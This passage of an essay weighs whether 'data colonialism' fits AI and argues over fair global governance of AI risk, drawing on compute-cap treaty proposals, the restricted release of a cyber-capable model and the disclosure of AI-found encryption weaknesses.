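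The comparison is harder to judge on monopoly. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. The islanders had been selling to its competitors, and the company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. No AI company can punish a country for changing supplier, and the Chinese open-weight models give most countries an alternative. But in May 2025 the American government tried to discourage one alternative, Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by warning that using them anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A country that heeded the warning and could not get a licence for Nvidia chips would have no good supplier of AI chips.

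Under the penal code of 1881, French officials in Algeria could punish Muslims for acts that were legal for French citizens. AI companies have no such rule, and their leaders do not claim that some races are fit to rule others. Quijano's term "coloniality" describes something weaker, the survival of colonial rankings without the laws that created them. Models' poor performance in Zulu and data workers' pay are some evidence of this. But the extra cost of using models in some languages and the dependence on American AI do not follow the old colonial divisions, so the new ranking only partly matches the old one.

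Historical colonialism and AI projects are most alike in their promises of help. Weltman (2026) notes in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* that Virginia's charter included the aim of bringing religion to people living in "Darkness and miserable Ignorance", but also reserved for the king a fifth of any gold and silver and a fifteenth of any copper. Nguyen suggests that Facebook's Free Basics may be a modern version of the civilising mission. But promising help is not wrong in itself, and some AI projects have kept their promises, including one that reduced diagnostic errors in Nairobi's clinics. Colonisers did wrong when they used such promises to justify overriding people who had refused, whereas Facebook had to accept India's decision to refuse Free Basics.

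### Objections to the language of empire

The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks that talk of empire explains less than the people who use it believe, because so little of colonialism's force carries over to AI. In *Digital Bandung*, his essay in The Ideas Letter, he recalls that after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance in 2013, critics of technology companies mostly talked about mind control. He considers empire a better theme because it draws attention to power, land and energy, and he grants that the word can rouse people to act. But he finds that it mainly expresses shock, and that many writers who use it picture an all-powerful centre that plunders and gives nothing back.

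Real empires used few of their own staff, ruled through local people, and traded. Slobodian points out that the silver of Potosí was valuable largely because China wanted it and wanted few other European goods. He also sees a problem with the Requerimiento comparison, because people living under colonial rule almost certainly noticed it, whereas most people don't notice companies collecting their data until somebody tells them.

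He proposes three other ideas from the history of empire. One is the comprador, a local intermediary who found goods for foreign traders or helped foreigners to govern. Many people and companies in the AI supply chain are in a similar position, including the traders who sell Rubaya's coltan abroad and the national telephone companies that run Nvidia's "AI factories". The idea also helps to explain why President Ruto volunteered a promise that nobody would take outsourcing companies to court again, which is hard to explain by American power over Kenya alone.

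Slobodian's second idea is the creole, a colonial-born person of settler or mixed descent, whom he takes as a model for people who are both exploited and better off. More than half of Americans have money in big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, so they profit from the data those companies collect about them. They also enjoy the companies' products. This undermines the claim that users everywhere are colonised. It barely weakens Kwet's version, in which the colonised are countries of the Global South, because few people there own shares in these companies.

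Slobodian's third idea, counter-colonisation, is that governments should acquire the practical ability to use the sovereignty they already have in law. He mentions Brazil's dispute with Elon Musk's social network X. Brazil's Supreme Court used a power that a colony would have lacked when it blocked X in August 2024 for defying its orders, and the company gave in within six weeks. All three ideas still compare the present with empire, so Slobodian improves the comparison more than he refutes it.

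In *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* (2020), the media scholar Stefano Calzati objects that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism, the companies that collect data, and the self as if each had a fixed essence, and so overlook the historical conditions that produced data collection. He re-examines their claims about China in particular. China is a difficult case for their theory because foreign powers forced unequal treaties on it in the nineteenth century, and its technology companies grew up behind censorship that kept American competitors out. If Alibaba and Amazon collect data in much the same way, Europe's colonial past may not be the reason.

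Couldry and Mejias list having two centres, China and the West, among the differences between data colonialism and historical colonialism, but they don't explain the difficulty this creates for the comparison. *'Data sovereignty' or 'Data colonialism'* (Calzati, 2022) examines Chinese involvement in Kenya's digital infrastructure, which is hard to classify as either. Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza with a Chinese loan. Kenya can now keep government records on its own soil, but on foreign equipment bought with borrowed money.

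Tuck and Yang argue that in countries founded by settlers, decolonisation has to mean returning land to Indigenous peoples. They object to using the word for other good causes, such as a fairer school curriculum, because this lets settlers feel innocent while keeping the land. They also criticise the phrase "We are all colonized", which may be true but implies that nobody is a settler. They were writing about education, but their point applies to any theory that treats an American living on former Cherokee land as a colonial subject of Facebook.

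Some writers on data have borrowed Tuck and Yang's slogan but not their demand, which concerns literal land. *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) includes a chapter called "Data colonialism is not a metaphor", which traces digital versions of the four areas in which Quijano thought colonisers exercised power: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. In the same book, Couldry calls data collection a "landgrab" but adds, "We don't mean a literal grab of land".

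Decolonial thinkers can also object that the theory of data colonialism uses too little of their work. The theory is mainly about the taking of resources. Quijano's charge that Europe took its own way of knowing to be universal recurs in it but is secondary. A government could accept the whole theory and pass a strict privacy law without ever asking whose knowledge AI models use as the standard.

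### Chartered companies and other replies

Critics can answer the point about conquest by citing the East India Company. It traded in India for 146 years before the Battle of Plassey, and the British Crown did not take over from it until 1858. An observer in 1700 would have seen a foreign company with warehouses, a few forts and many willing customers. Nguyen concludes that companies can be colonial powers, and the history also shows that a company that looks harmless can later become a ruler.

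Immanuel Kant saw this danger in 1795. As Ypi recounts, he complained that trading companies had brought soldiers into the East Indies while pretending only to set up trading posts, and he thought China and Japan wise to restrict such visitors. Japan, for example, confined the Dutch to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. India's ban on Free Basics was the same kind of restriction.

The East India Company had powers that no AI company has. English monarchs granted it a monopoly and the right to make war, and from 1765 it collected Bengal's taxes. Governments can tax, fine or block Google and OpenAI, just as Brazil blocked X. The precedent would be much more worrying if an AI company began to collect taxes or run a police force.

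Nkrumah's concept of neocolonialism avoids the difficulty because it never required conquest. It does require an outsider who directs the country's policy, and critics have to show that there is one in each case. Congo's promise to the United States to change its tax law is a far better example than Kenyans' subscriptions to ChatGPT. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Couldry and Mejias discuss, warns against a "neocolonialism pitfall", the assumption that any unequal relation between countries is neocolonial. People who assume this tend to see former colonies only as victims, and so would overlook Congo's cobalt quotas and the Kenyan judges who claimed authority over Meta.

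Couldry and Mejias define colonialism by its function, which is to take resources and make this seem normal. They rely on this definition to answer critics who point out that data companies use no brutal violence, arguing that colonial methods always varied and that colonisers came to rely more on law and science. But colonial law worked partly because troops could enforce it.

Their definition is also too broad, because it leaves out the subordination of one people to another. English landlords who fenced off common land took a resource, and Parliament made it respectable, yet historians seldom call this colonialism. Nguyen's argument has a related weakness. He says that if data colonialism exists, colonialism cannot require territory or violence. That is true, but someone who is sure that colonialism requires them can conclude that data colonialism is not colonialism.

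### What made colonialism wrong

These disputes about definition would matter less if colonialism had a distinctive wrong that required neither armies nor land. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Moore (2016) sorts their views by how many injustices they consider distinctive to colonialism, from none to three.

On the simplest view, colonialism was wrong because of the killing, enslavement, theft and exploitation that came with it. Bufacchi (2017) stresses the extreme violence that colonisers used to secure arbitrary power over the colonised. This view explains why colonialism was so much worse than an unfair trade deal, but its focus on such severe wrongs means it hardly applies to AI. A critic can still condemn particular harms, such as the trauma of content moderators in Nairobi, but calling that harm colonial adds little, and proper warnings, care and compensation would largely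 address it.

A view based on harm also makes it natural to weigh the harm against benefits. *So What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2024) describes a tradition of weighing colonialism this way, and a defender of AI could likewise count the results from Nairobi's clinics as benefits. *On Relational Injustice* rejects this weighing, arguing that the unequal relation between colonizer and colonized would have made colonialism wrong even if its benefits had exceeded its harms.

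Ypi's 2013 article is the best-known account of what is wrong with such a relation. Ypi argues that even a benign colonial government would do wrong, because colonialism creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. This can happen when one side forces the association on the other, or when the rules of the association give one side less of a say. She compares it to a forced marriage, which is wrong even if the husband is rich, handsome and sophisticated.

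Territory helps to distinguish colonialism from related wrongs such as apartheid, but for Ypi it isn't what makes colonialism wrong. She therefore sees no continuing injustice in Guadeloupe, which still belongs to France but whose people are full citizens with representatives in the French parliament. She does see one in African countries that are formally independent but still depend on France in almost all economic and political matters.

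Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, tests this account by imagining that Sweden takes over Canada peacefully, without asking, and governs it justly, with equal rights for everyone. It is not obvious whom Sweden has wronged. If Sweden has wronged each Canadian who didn't consent, then it also wrongs Swedish anarchists, who never consented to Sweden, and every state would be colonial. If Sweden has wronged Canada as a collective, then taking over a tyranny would also be wrong merely because the tyrannical state objected, even if its subjects welcomed the change.

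Valentini thinks neither answer works. She concludes that colonialism was wrong for countless reasons but involved no distinctive procedural wrong, meaning a wrong in how the colonisers took and exercised power, whatever they did with it. People may feel uneasy about the Canadian case only because real takeovers are so often violent.

Renzo (2019) argues in *Why Colonialism is Wrong* that colonisers undermine a community's capacity to decide its own future. He rejects a revised consent account, on which the wrong lies in ruling people against their will. That account would distinguish Algerians from French people, since few in either group ever had a chance to consent to French rule, but most Algerians rejected it and most French people did not. Renzo objects that it would also make Russia's annexation of Crimea a case of colonialism. Colonisers could undermine a community's capacity to decide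 its own future without a massacre, but this standard is still hard for critics of AI to meet. For example, a chatbot that nudges Indian writers towards American phrasing doesn't stop India from governing itself.

Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that the wrong lies in regarding the colonised, like children, as incapable of managing their own affairs. This attitude can outlast colonial rule, and Marc Andreessen's tweet about India and Free Basics came close to it. Weltman replies that some terrible colonial projects began without it. Virginia's charter let the colonists mint coins for trading with the native people, which would have been pointless if the king had thought the native people unable to bargain. AI companies, too, generally treat Kenyans as competent customers and workers, so Agrawal and Buchanan's criticism would not apply to most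 of what the companies do.

Ypi's account applies to AI more easily than the others. She extends it to states that deny others equality in commercial exchange to win advantages for their own companies. She writes that the difference between such states and the old East India companies and their sponsors is "only of degree rather than kind". The American chip rules fit this description fairly well, even though the United States used no soldiers and claimed no territory, because they require Brazilian buyers to get licences that companies headquartered in the United States do not need. A ChatGPT subscription fits much less well, because a customer does not join a political association by signing a contract with a company.

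Ypi's account may be too broad. Every large economy makes rules that affect foreigners who have no vote on them. Japanese carmakers must meet European safety standards to sell in Europe, but few people would call Japan a colony for that reason. To explain why chips are different, a critic has to add that Brazil cannot find another supplier of advanced chips or do much harm to the United States in return. But that is a complaint about dependency, which critics can make without mentioning colonialism. If Valentini is right, dropping the word "colonial" would weaken their case very little.

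The choice of account affects the remedy. Someone who objects to exploitation should want higher wages and better prices for minerals, while someone who objects to dependence should want more suppliers. On Ypi's view, a country could have all of these and still have a complaint, because it would lack a vote on the rules it lives under. Guadeloupe has such a vote in Paris.

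## Limiting access to AI in the name of safety

People who object to dependence want more countries to have powerful AI, while many who worry about catastrophic risk want fewer developers to have it. These aims conflict most over models that can break into computer networks or help make weapons, and over future systems that humans might fail to control.

### Two developers or ten

Suppose that every developer of a dangerous system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The world escapes only if all of them avoid it, so the total risk for n developers is:

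1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is about 4 per cent for two developers and 18 per cent for ten, which seems to justify leaving frontier AI to the United States and China. But the 2 per cent is invented, and other assumptions can reverse the ranking:

| Assumption | Risk with two developers | Risk with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 2% risk | 4% | 18% |
| The ten share safety methods, which cut their risk to 0.3% each | 4% | 3% |
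| All rely on one method, which has a 2% chance of failing everywhere | 2% | 2% |
| Rivalry raises the two developers' risk to 10% each | 19% | 18% |
| The two also have a 20% chance of abusing their power, and the ten have none | 23% | 18% |

The danger of a race is a weaker argument for spreading AI than the table suggests, because ten developers could race too. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in which more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. The danger of a race is therefore a reason to prefer ten developers to two only if the two great powers are much more hostile to each other than the ten would be.

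The risk of abuse of power is a better argument against limiting access. If ten developers would keep one another in check, leaving AI to two is more dangerous once the chance that those two will abuse it exceeds about 15 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance, so two people who agree about the risk of accidents could still disagree about concentration because one of them trusts the American and Chinese governments more.

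### A treaty that caps training

Another option is for nobody to build the most dangerous systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would ban building AI much smarter than humans at everything until developers can do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers human extinction a likely result of the current AI race. They also worry about concentrated power, and warn that one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

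Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone can train without permission.

Governments would have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap, so the 4,096 that India lent to Sarvam would reach it in:

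730 days × 16 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 2.9 days

The trillion-parameter model that Sarvam plans would very probably be illegal, but adapting an existing model would usually remain free of controls. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter model like Nigeria's N-ATLAS on a billion more tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations (roughly six per parameter for each token), about 1/200 of the level that requires approval.

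The cap would also bind American and Chinese companies, which train most of the largest models. But they could keep running their existing models, and nobody else could train a competitor. The treaty would stop the gap between countries from growing but make it harder to close.

The treaty would divide voting power among countries far less equally than it would apply the ban. Its executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto over any decision. They could invite other countries to join discussions and could admit new members. Scher and colleagues say this reflects who has power over AI, and that a small council can act quickly. They expect most countries to join the treaty once they understand the danger, but would allow sanctions against those that don't.

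### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, from general release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. The 11 launch partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, are all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

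Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that British banks got access at the end of April. Euro-area finance ministers also demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see the model's findings.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. The company estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya has about 55 million inhabitants, so a bank or water company serving only Kenya would probably seem less important by this measure.

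Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 14 of the countries. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only listed country in the Global South, though the list is probably incomplete.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which has the stronger safeguards of the two. Because the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and some other early users kept access to the earlier Mythos preview, while the EU's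 cybersecurity agency lost it.

Two weeks later the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile and argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about a shared danger. Access still varies by country. On 30 November Anthropic offered the newer Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

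*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the leaders of seven rich democracies considered a scheme to give a limited number of partners access to these models, while China appealed to the countries left out. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping said closer partnerships could prevent "historical injustice in AI", according to Fortune (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years. That is 1,000 a year for more than 100 countries, so free Chinese models will probably matter to them much more than the training.

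The Indian newspaper The Tribune asked whether the world was comfortable with such capabilities being held by a few companies and "parcelled out to chosen partners". It also cited a security company's finding that small open models could reproduce much of Mythos's analysis. If that is right, the restrictions kept out fewer attackers than they seemed to, although analysing a flaw is easier than carrying out an attack.

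The best defence of the scheme is that outsiders benefited from it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a repaired web browser protects people in Lagos as well as in London if they install the update. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, so it was offering defenders a temporary head start, although a bank in Lagos that had written its own software did not get one.

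### The nuclear bargain

Proposals for restricting AI resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, more often than any other treaty. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised not to help others get the bomb, and the other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire it. In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

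India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998, a few months after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, published an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons indefinitely while denying others the same protection. If nuclear deterrence kept the peace in the West, he saw no reason it shouldn't work in India. The complaint of unequal treatment was fair, but India's solution was to join the privileged group, which left non-nuclear countries no better off.

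The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China is building more warheads. The promise of peaceful nuclear technology also became a weaker reward for restraint in 2008, when the main exporters agreed to sell it to India even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

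The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would also have to give up superintelligence, although its decision-making would be less fair. The draft compares its executive council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 member countries and no vetoes.

Software is also much harder to contain than bombs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while anyone who steals a model can copy it for almost nothing. Inspectors can count AI chips, but the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a given ability takes a third as many operations each year. After five years, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need:

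10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

Anyone could then train it without permission under the original limits. The draft therefore bans much AI research and lets officials lower the limits, which would tighten controls on universities in poorer countries year after year.

The world has also survived four more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever controls it, so a treaty as successful as the nuclear one would not be enough. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations, but peaceful uses of AI are harder to separate from dangerous ones, because a system that finds security flaws for a bank to repair can also help a thief exploit them.

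### Underdevelopment or protection

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) call the present approach "security-through-scarcity" and say it amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. They argue that compute limits ration AI by wealth and alliances, and push poorer countries into renting it from richer ones. The limits also miss many weapons. Ukraine's army, for example, uses small AI models on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. Compute limits may therefore hold back people in Africa or Southeast Asia while foreign companies keep selling governments there surveillance tools that need little compute.

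How much a limit restrains poorer countries depends on where governments set it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set special requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed above, Sarvam's chips would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, and India had lent them for only six months. The threshold was therefore never a barrier to development in India, let alone Kenya. The criticism applies much more to the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations and to the abandoned American plan for national chip quotas.

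Supporters of restrictions can reply that poorer countries would suffer most if dangerous models spread. The IMF warns that these countries may be "disproportionately exposed" to attackers looking for weak defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*. In an example from before Mythos, a ransomware attack on one technology supplier disrupted payments at nearly 300 small Indian banks in July 2024 (FinDev Gateway, 2026).

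This is as good a reason to give such models to the defenders of those 300 banks as it is to keep them from criminals. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) describes the Global South as "an early bearer of consequences" that has little part in deciding which risks are acceptable. A policy that withholds a model from attackers everywhere but gives it to defenders mainly in rich countries partly supports this description.

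### What would make restraint fair

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better precedent than the nuclear treaty. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply, and rich countries cover the poorer countries' extra costs through a fund, whose committee has seven members from each group. But manufacturers soon found substitutes for the chemicals, and a country that can't use the most capable AI may have no good substitute.

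Compensation would be cheap at present. The IMF paper that valued the time AI saves put it at 0.1 per cent of GDP in low-income countries, whose combined GDP is roughly $600 billion:

$600 billion × 0.1% = $600 million a year

That sum is a little over three days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, and it would pay for the loss of all AI, not just the newest models. But countries that accept a long halt would give up future gains, which could be far larger and that nobody can yet put a value on.

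For models like Mythos, practical help would matter more than compensation for lost income. A national cybersecurity team in Nairobi could get access at the same time as one in London, if it met the same security conditions. It would also need money to act on what it found. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, says in The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos “can be used to destroy the financial system”* that repairing software is expensive and that advanced economies must find a way to help. At launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The donations help everyone who uses the software, but they don't cover a Kenyan bank's cost of installing the repairs.

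Sharing a model is harder to justify for dangers other than cyberattacks. Just Security notes that selective release suits cyber risks unusually well, because defenders can use the same ability to repair software on a large scale. A health ministry can't protect its citizens from a new virus in the same way. If governments withheld a model that could design viruses, fair terms might instead include vaccines, laboratory equipment and early warning of outbreaks.

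Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) observe in *Voice and Access in AI* that most of the world's people live in countries with little access to AI and little part in governing it. Fair limits on AI would have to improve both. Countries that accept limits could ask to vote on where they are set and for them to expire on a fixed date unless members renew them. Access without such guarantees can disappear quickly. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June 2026, and the American order took it away within days.

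## Whether a few powers may decide on catastrophic risk for everyone

Later in 2026, American companies and officials had to decide who should learn of a danger that most of the world shares. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptography used worldwide, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and Wi-Fi traffic secret. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

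These weaknesses do not threaten human survival. But much the same companies and officials would decide what to do about a model that did.

### Who knew and who was at risk

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, in talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether every company complied.

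Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The public got a general warning on 2 December. Eight technology companies, all American, backed it the same day, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI mentions only the US government, though other governments may have heard in private.

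Outsiders can't tell exactly who is at risk while the algorithms remain secret. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed only that the algorithms are in use and that there is no immediate threat. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, a newer kind that the weaknesses do not affect, and devices that update automatically will get it. The remaining risk is therefore mostly to old phones and neglected office systems, which are probably more common in poorer countries.

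An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a way to decrypt them becomes available. The NSA has an interest in reading foreign messages, and it was among the first to learn of the weaknesses. Nobody has shown that it exploited them, but a diplomat in Nairobi cannot check whether it did.

Telling every government how the attacks work would have been reckless. Suppose that each one has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the methods before the world has switched to safer encryption. With five governments, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent. With all 193 members of the United Nations, it is:

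1 − 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 86 per cent

A private warning that left out the attack methods would have been much safer. A central bank can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how an attack works. The NSA's December guidance shows what such a warning could contain. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance told operators of sensitive American networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

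Rivals can infer from even a vague warning that there is something to find, and a warning can cause panic. Cryptocurrencies plunged after the December warnings, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official saying that people don't have to hoard food. Warning governments five months earlier would also have had a limited benefit. Britain wants its most important systems to switch by the end of 2030, so it would have gained only about a tenth more time. The case for telling more governments in the summer is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

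VandeHei calls the cooperation between companies and government smart and proactive, but others worry about who is in charge of it. Vegter (2026) is more worried by the NSA's push to control cryptography research than by the weaknesses themselves, in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, a commentary on a South African news site. Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials similarly fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether European systems are secure.

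### Who should have a say

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, because whom a decision affects depends partly on what people decide. His objection is a good reason not to poll Kenyans on American farm subsidies, but it has little force against including them in decisions about human extinction, which would affect everybody. For the cryptographic weaknesses, giving other countries a say might have meant consulting a few trusted representatives, since a public vote would have defeated the purpose.

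Some democratic theorists prefer a narrower rule, under which only people who have to obey a law are entitled to a say in it. A Nigerian doesn't have to obey an American law on testing models, so on this view she has no claim to help write it, even if a badly tested model could kill her. The rule works well for taxes and speed limits, but under it a country has no duty to consult foreigners whom it endangers but doesn't give orders to.

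The Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that people who judge AI governance only by its outcomes overlook how decisions are made. They hold that global AI governance needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, and that much of the existing governance falls short. Participation figures support their view. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred other countries had joined none.

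Chesterman also objects to the word "we" in writing about AI governance. One 600-page book on the subject uses it more than 400 times, although private companies make many of the important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it. The American government has largely accepted this in public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the government's September 2026 accord with AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

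Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit want people to be able to challenge those who have power over them, which is different from giving them a vote. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Brazilians can at least comment on a published chip rule, but neither they nor most Americans can comment on a secret review. A government could reduce this problem without revealing dangerous methods, for instance by publishing its reasons once the danger has passed and letting independent experts from several countries inspect its records.

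### Consent and results

People don't normally have to accept a serious risk that someone else creates for profit. But if everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a village. As a compromise, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Air travel may pass this test for people in Lagos, because Nigerian planes also fly over other countries and Nigerians benefit from foreign planes.

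Frontier AI distributes risk unfairly, since the United States and China can expose Nigeria to catastrophic risk and Nigeria can't do the same to them. Nigerians might still benefit overall if it brought them enough medicine and income, but today they have no guarantee of either.

Other philosophers judge power mainly by what it achieves. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate for someone if following its instructions helps her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. A small bank in Nairobi would probably do better to follow the NSA's advice on encryption than to invent its own. So by Raz's test, a foreign agency can have some authority even over people who never chose it.

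That authority would be limited. Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. How large a chance of extinction to accept in return for faster growth is very plausibly one of those matters, unlike how to configure a bank's encryption, because the answer depends on what people value as much as on what experts know.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, 2006) judges institutions by both their results and their procedures. It argues that bodies such as the World Trade Organization can be legitimate without a world democracy. Such a body, it says, should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and behave with integrity. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge it and contest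 its terms.

The American handling of the cryptographic weaknesses probably meets the standard for benefits, since someone had to coordinate the response and the NSA had the expertise. It fails the standard for information, though some of that failure was unavoidable. Most democracies had no chance to consent. The race to build more capable AI does worse, because there is no joint institution whose legitimacy could be judged. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

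### Half the gains and 4 per cent of the people

There is also an economic reason to distrust such decisions, and it does not depend on bad motives. Suppose that a state with 4 per cent of the world's people would get half of the gains from a dangerous AI system, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Call the total value of the gains G and the total loss from a catastrophe L. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected loss is p × L. The world as a whole should accept the risk only while the gains are at least that large, so the highest risk it would accept is:

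p(world) = G ÷ L

The state counts only what happens to its own citizens, which is half of the gains and 4 per cent of the loss:

p(state) = 0.5G ÷ 0.04L = 12.5 × G ÷ L

It therefore accepts a risk 12.5 times as high as the world would. If the gains were worth 8 million lives, a world of 8 billion people would accept at most a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The state would accept a 1.25 per cent chance, which means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

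(This treats the gains as certain. If they arrive only when there is no catastrophe, the factor of 12.5 applies to the odds instead of the probability, which makes almost no difference for small risks.)

The ratio is just the decision-makers' share of the gains divided by their share of the losses, so it is easy to see what would change it:

| Who decides | Gains they count | Losses they count | Risk accepted, with the world at 1 |
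|---|---|---|---|
| The state, counting only its citizens | 50% | 4% | 12.5 |
| The same state, counting a foreigner as a tenth of a citizen | 55% | 13.6% | 4.0 |
| Two states with 80% of the gains and 21% of the people | 80% | 21% | 3.8 |
| The same state, if it kept only 4% of the gains | 4% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Everyone outside the state | 50% | 96% | 0.5 |

A state that cares even a little about foreigners accepts much less risk. Bringing in a second great power also lowers the accepted risk, as long as the two don't race each other. If the state shared the gains in proportion to population, it would accept the same risk as the world would, even though nobody else had a vote. Sharing the gains, which is usually demanded for the sake of fairness, would therefore also make the decision safer.

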